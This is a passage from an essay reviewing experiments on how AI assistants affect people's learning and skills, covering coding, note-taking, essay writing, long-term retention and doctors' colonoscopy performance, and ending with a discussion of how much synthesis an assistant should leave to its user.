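People who took hints did about as well as people who had no assistant, while those who took answers did worse. But people chose how to use the assistant. In the table, the 37 people who ignored it solved 89% of the problems, while the 277 who never had one solved 77%, though neither group received any help. Those who ignored it were probably already more able or more motivated. The groups' scores on the earlier test did not clearly differ, but that test had only three easy problems. Differences in ability or motivation may also explain some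 of the gap between people who took hints and those who took answers.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and keep people from finding out what they can do. A simpler explanation is that the people working alone had practised more, since they had just done 11 fraction problems themselves and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. The others also started the final problems immediately after losing the assistant, so they might have skipped more out of annoyance that would pass by the next day.

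*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. People who asked an AI for help in the study's middle phase later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. Here, too, participants chose whether to ask for help. Their speed while they had the AI overestimated their speed without it, so an employer or teacher who sees only assisted work could easily misjudge them.

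### Learning to code with an assistant

Experienced workers can also learn less when an assistant does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' coding experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once and that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

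The programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how. Those without AI also found the tasks harder and believed they had learned more, so people had some sense that the assistant reduced their learning.

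The AI group gained little in return. It was not clearly faster overall, although all 26 of its members finished the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 people without AI. Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing prompts.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What people did | People | Minutes on the tasks | Quiz score |
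|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

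The last row matters most for the question of synthesis. These two people let the AI do all the writing, then questioned it until they understood the result. If this works in general, users could still learn when an assistant does the whole job. But two people are too few to establish that, and those who thought to ask questions may already have been the strongest programmers.

The four people who kept asking the AI to find errors were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and learned the least, scoring 24%. Relying on the AI to diagnose errors may have kept them from learning, or they may have asked so often because they were already struggling.

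Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and sells its own coding assistant, connects the result to oversight, since people need these skills to catch errors in AI-written code. However, participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and it covered a library they had known for about half an hour. They had also been told to work as fast as possible. The trial shows that people learned less in one session, but it did not test whether they would have caught up after a week of using Trio at work.

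### Leaving part of the work to the user

If doing everything for people teaches them too little and doing nothing leaves them overloaded, an intermediate amount of help might work best. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, tested this with 30 students who had trouble taking notes. Each student watched three short lectures, with a different kind of AI help for each:

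- a live transcript
- a brief summary of each passage, about every 15 seconds
- structured notes that combined several passages, every minute or two.

Students could drag any of this material into their own notes. After each lecture they answered five questions from memory, then revised their answers with their notes open.

| Kind of help | Score from memory | Score with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 11.9 | 13.3 |
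| Brief summaries | 13.9 | 15.3 |
| Structured notes | 10.3 | 12.1 |

Students did best on both tests with the brief summaries. With the structured notes, they did worst on the test from memory and no better than with the transcript on the test where they could look things up, even though the researchers had checked that the notes were accurate. One student knew the answers were in the notes but "couldn't remember where".

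This study also measured useful and wasted effort separately. Students found the transcript much harder to read than the summaries (4.6 against 3.1 on a seven-point scale), and it didn't help them learn more. Their overall mental effort did not clearly differ between the three kinds of help, but they spent it differently. With brief summaries, students rewrote 40% of the pieces they dragged into their notes, compared with 8% with structured notes.

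Students learned least from the structured notes, but they preferred them and rated them highest for improving their understanding. An assistant trained on such ratings would shift towards giving this kind of help.

However, the structured notes differed from the summaries in more than completeness. They arrived up to two minutes after the lecturer had spoken and in larger pieces, which may have made them hard to follow during the lecture. The students were also tested straight after the lecture, and the structured notes might have served them better if they had needed the material a month later.

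Another approach is to withhold finished text until the user has made a start, while keeping all other help available. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) built such an assistant, Engage-to-Unlock, at Google DeepMind and tested it with 398 people. Participants wrote an essay about the four-day working week from summaries of four sources. The assistant could ask questions and give guidance from the start, but wrote text only after the essay contained a position and a reason for it. Then, without AI help, everyone judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Half of the passages contained an error.

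Of the three other groups, one had no AI, one had an ordinary chatbot, and one had an assistant that began writing text after a set delay, regardless of what the writer had done by then. The delay was copied from someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group.

| Access to AI | Writing, minutes | Judging passages, minutes | Total, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 21.0 | 43.6 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 23.3 | 22.2 | 45.5 |
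| Engage-to-Unlock | 28.0 | 17.4 | 45.4 |
| Copied delay | 27.6 | 20.3 | 47.9 |

Engage-to-Unlock users spent about five minutes longer writing than people with the ordinary chatbot, then about five minutes less judging the passages. They were no better at telling sound passages from faulty ones, and accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group. On average, they took 27% of their essay's words directly from the AI, compared with 47% for people with the ordinary chatbot. Of the 98 people who unlocked finished text, only 46 asked for any.

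Su and colleagues suggest that people who formed their own view first had a better basis for judging the passages. But the people without AI wrote their whole essay themselves and still took 21 minutes, so early thinking alone does not seem to explain the faster checking. Perhaps the assistant's questions also helped, though the group with the copied delay had those questions too and was slower. That comparison is less reliable, because the researchers recruited this group later and a faulty timer kept 14 of its members from unlocking anything.

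The experiment didn't test what people could write on their own afterwards, so it is evidence about checking, not lasting skill. The main advantage of its approach over the cognitive forcing functions tried on AI plans is that people had to do part of the task instead of answering a question about the AI's work. The approach also took no more time overall than using the ordinary chatbot.

Education research has found mixed results for such designs. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, November 2026) identifies 52 studies with strong causal evidence in a collection of 1,686 papers, and 42 of the 52 are about tools for students. Two studies of US college-level students found no clear benefit from making them try a task before they could use AI, or from having the AI step in when they seemed to struggle instead of waiting to be asked. Contrary to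 the high school maths trial, another study found that 199 college students learned more when GPT-5 gave them the answer and an explanation immediately than when it began with encouragement and hints.

Walker and colleagues point out that the hints in the maths trial came from teachers, whereas GPT-5 wrote its own and eventually revealed the answer. The content of a hint may therefore matter more than whether the assistant held something back. Overall, they find that students tend to learn more when they use AI to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but neither use consistently helps or harms learning.

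The person can also do the task while the AI comments on it. Fan cites a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI judged and guided their attempts. They improved by almost one standard deviation, which would move an average person to about the 84th percentile of the starting group. Because people compose every response themselves, they can improve without any compromise over how much the assistant writes.

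### Weeks and months later

Most of the experiments above tested people within about an hour of using AI. A few waited longer, and their results conflict. In one trial that Fan reviews, 120 students studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or in the traditional way. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another trial, with 211 US undergraduates, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained after a week. Students who had asked the assistant to explain things kept more of the gain than those who had it draft their essay.

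The 45-day test had the longest delay of any learning experiment that Fan or Walker and colleagues describe. The lasting gains in the Stanford review were measured in follow-ups of three days to a week, and Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether AI can improve learning in the long term. Some trials covered longer periods of use. In a five-month Python course, 770 Taiwanese high school students all had the same AI tutor, but some received exercises in an order adapted to their progress. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others on an exam without AI. Because every student had the tutor, the trial measured only the effect of the exercise order.

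Records of 3.2 million interactions on an online maths platform provide less precise evidence over a longer period. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on practice problems they could paste into a chatbot as text than on problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. In supervised tests, their results on the text problems also fell relative to the graph problems. This comparison is useful because a general decline in effort or teaching would probably have affected both kinds of problem. However, the records don't show which students used ChatGPT.

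None of these students had a fully formed skill to lose. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. Their AI was software that helps detect growths during the examination, not a chatbot. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

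*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 2025 study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before four centres introduced the software with examinations done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

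If the software caused the drop in detection, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier. But the doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and the mix of patients may have changed. For example, if doctors began to use the software for the patients most likely to have adenomas, those examined without it would have had fewer to find. The review also mentions seasonal variation and trends over time. The researchers adjusted for several factors and still found lower odds of detection after the software arrived, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

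The review found no other direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance declines after they use AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since taken up the question in a prospective trial, in which researchers plan the measurements before doctors start using the software. The trial includes doctors with different levels of experience, which matters because a beginner may learn from seeing what the software detects, while an expert has more skill to lose by relying on it.

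Even a sound result from colonoscopy would be weak evidence about skill at synthesis. Spotting a growth on a screen is a quick visual judgement that a doctor repeats many times a day, whereas a manager might compare suppliers once every few years. A skill practised that rarely may fade with or without AI.

Companies that run AI assistants have years of usage records, but these show what people asked for and received, not what they could do alone. Fan describes Anthropic's analysis of 574,740 student conversations, in which about 47% of interactions were little more than an instruction and an output. Students most often handed over creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%), the kinds of thinking closest to synthesis. Fan argues that these data cannot show whether students are losing skill, and proposes linking usage records, with users' consent, to their results on tests taken without AI.

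### What unmerged replies could teach

None of these studies compared people who received separate replies with people who received the same content merged. The note-taking study comes closest, and it seems at first to favour assistants that leave synthesis to the user. Students learned most when they had to combine short summaries themselves, and least when the AI had already combined them.

But those summaries were very different from a week of chat replies. Each was a sentence or two long and linked to the lecturer's own words, and they arrived in order and did not contradict each other. The AI had already condensed the lecture and left the students to select and combine. The manager's dozen replies are long and repetitive, and two give different prices without explanation. Reading them is more like working from the transcript, which students found tiring and learned less from.

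The replies also lack the main advantage of the web links in Melumad and Yun's experiments, which was that people who followed links read the sources and decided for themselves what mattered. Someone who merges an assistant's replies is combining summaries, and may never see an original source such as a supplier's price list. They do the tedious merging, but the assistant has already done much of the reading and selecting they would have learned from.

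How much an assistant should leave to the user therefore depends on whether the user needs the skill. The manager just wants to hire a supplier and loses little by receiving one merged comparison. A trainee who will spend the next ten years advising firms on payroll would lose a good deal if an assistant merged everything unasked. The assistant could instead give the trainee the current prices with their sources, ask which supplier looks best and why, and then comment on the answer. An assistant often can't tell which kind of user it has, but it can ask, or the user can say.

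Some people need both the finished result and the skill. An engineer who reviews an agent's changes to overtime code is paid to get them approved, but also has to be able to recognize a wrong payslip. Calculating a few payslips by hand each month would take little time and keep that ability in use, and the agent could do the rest.
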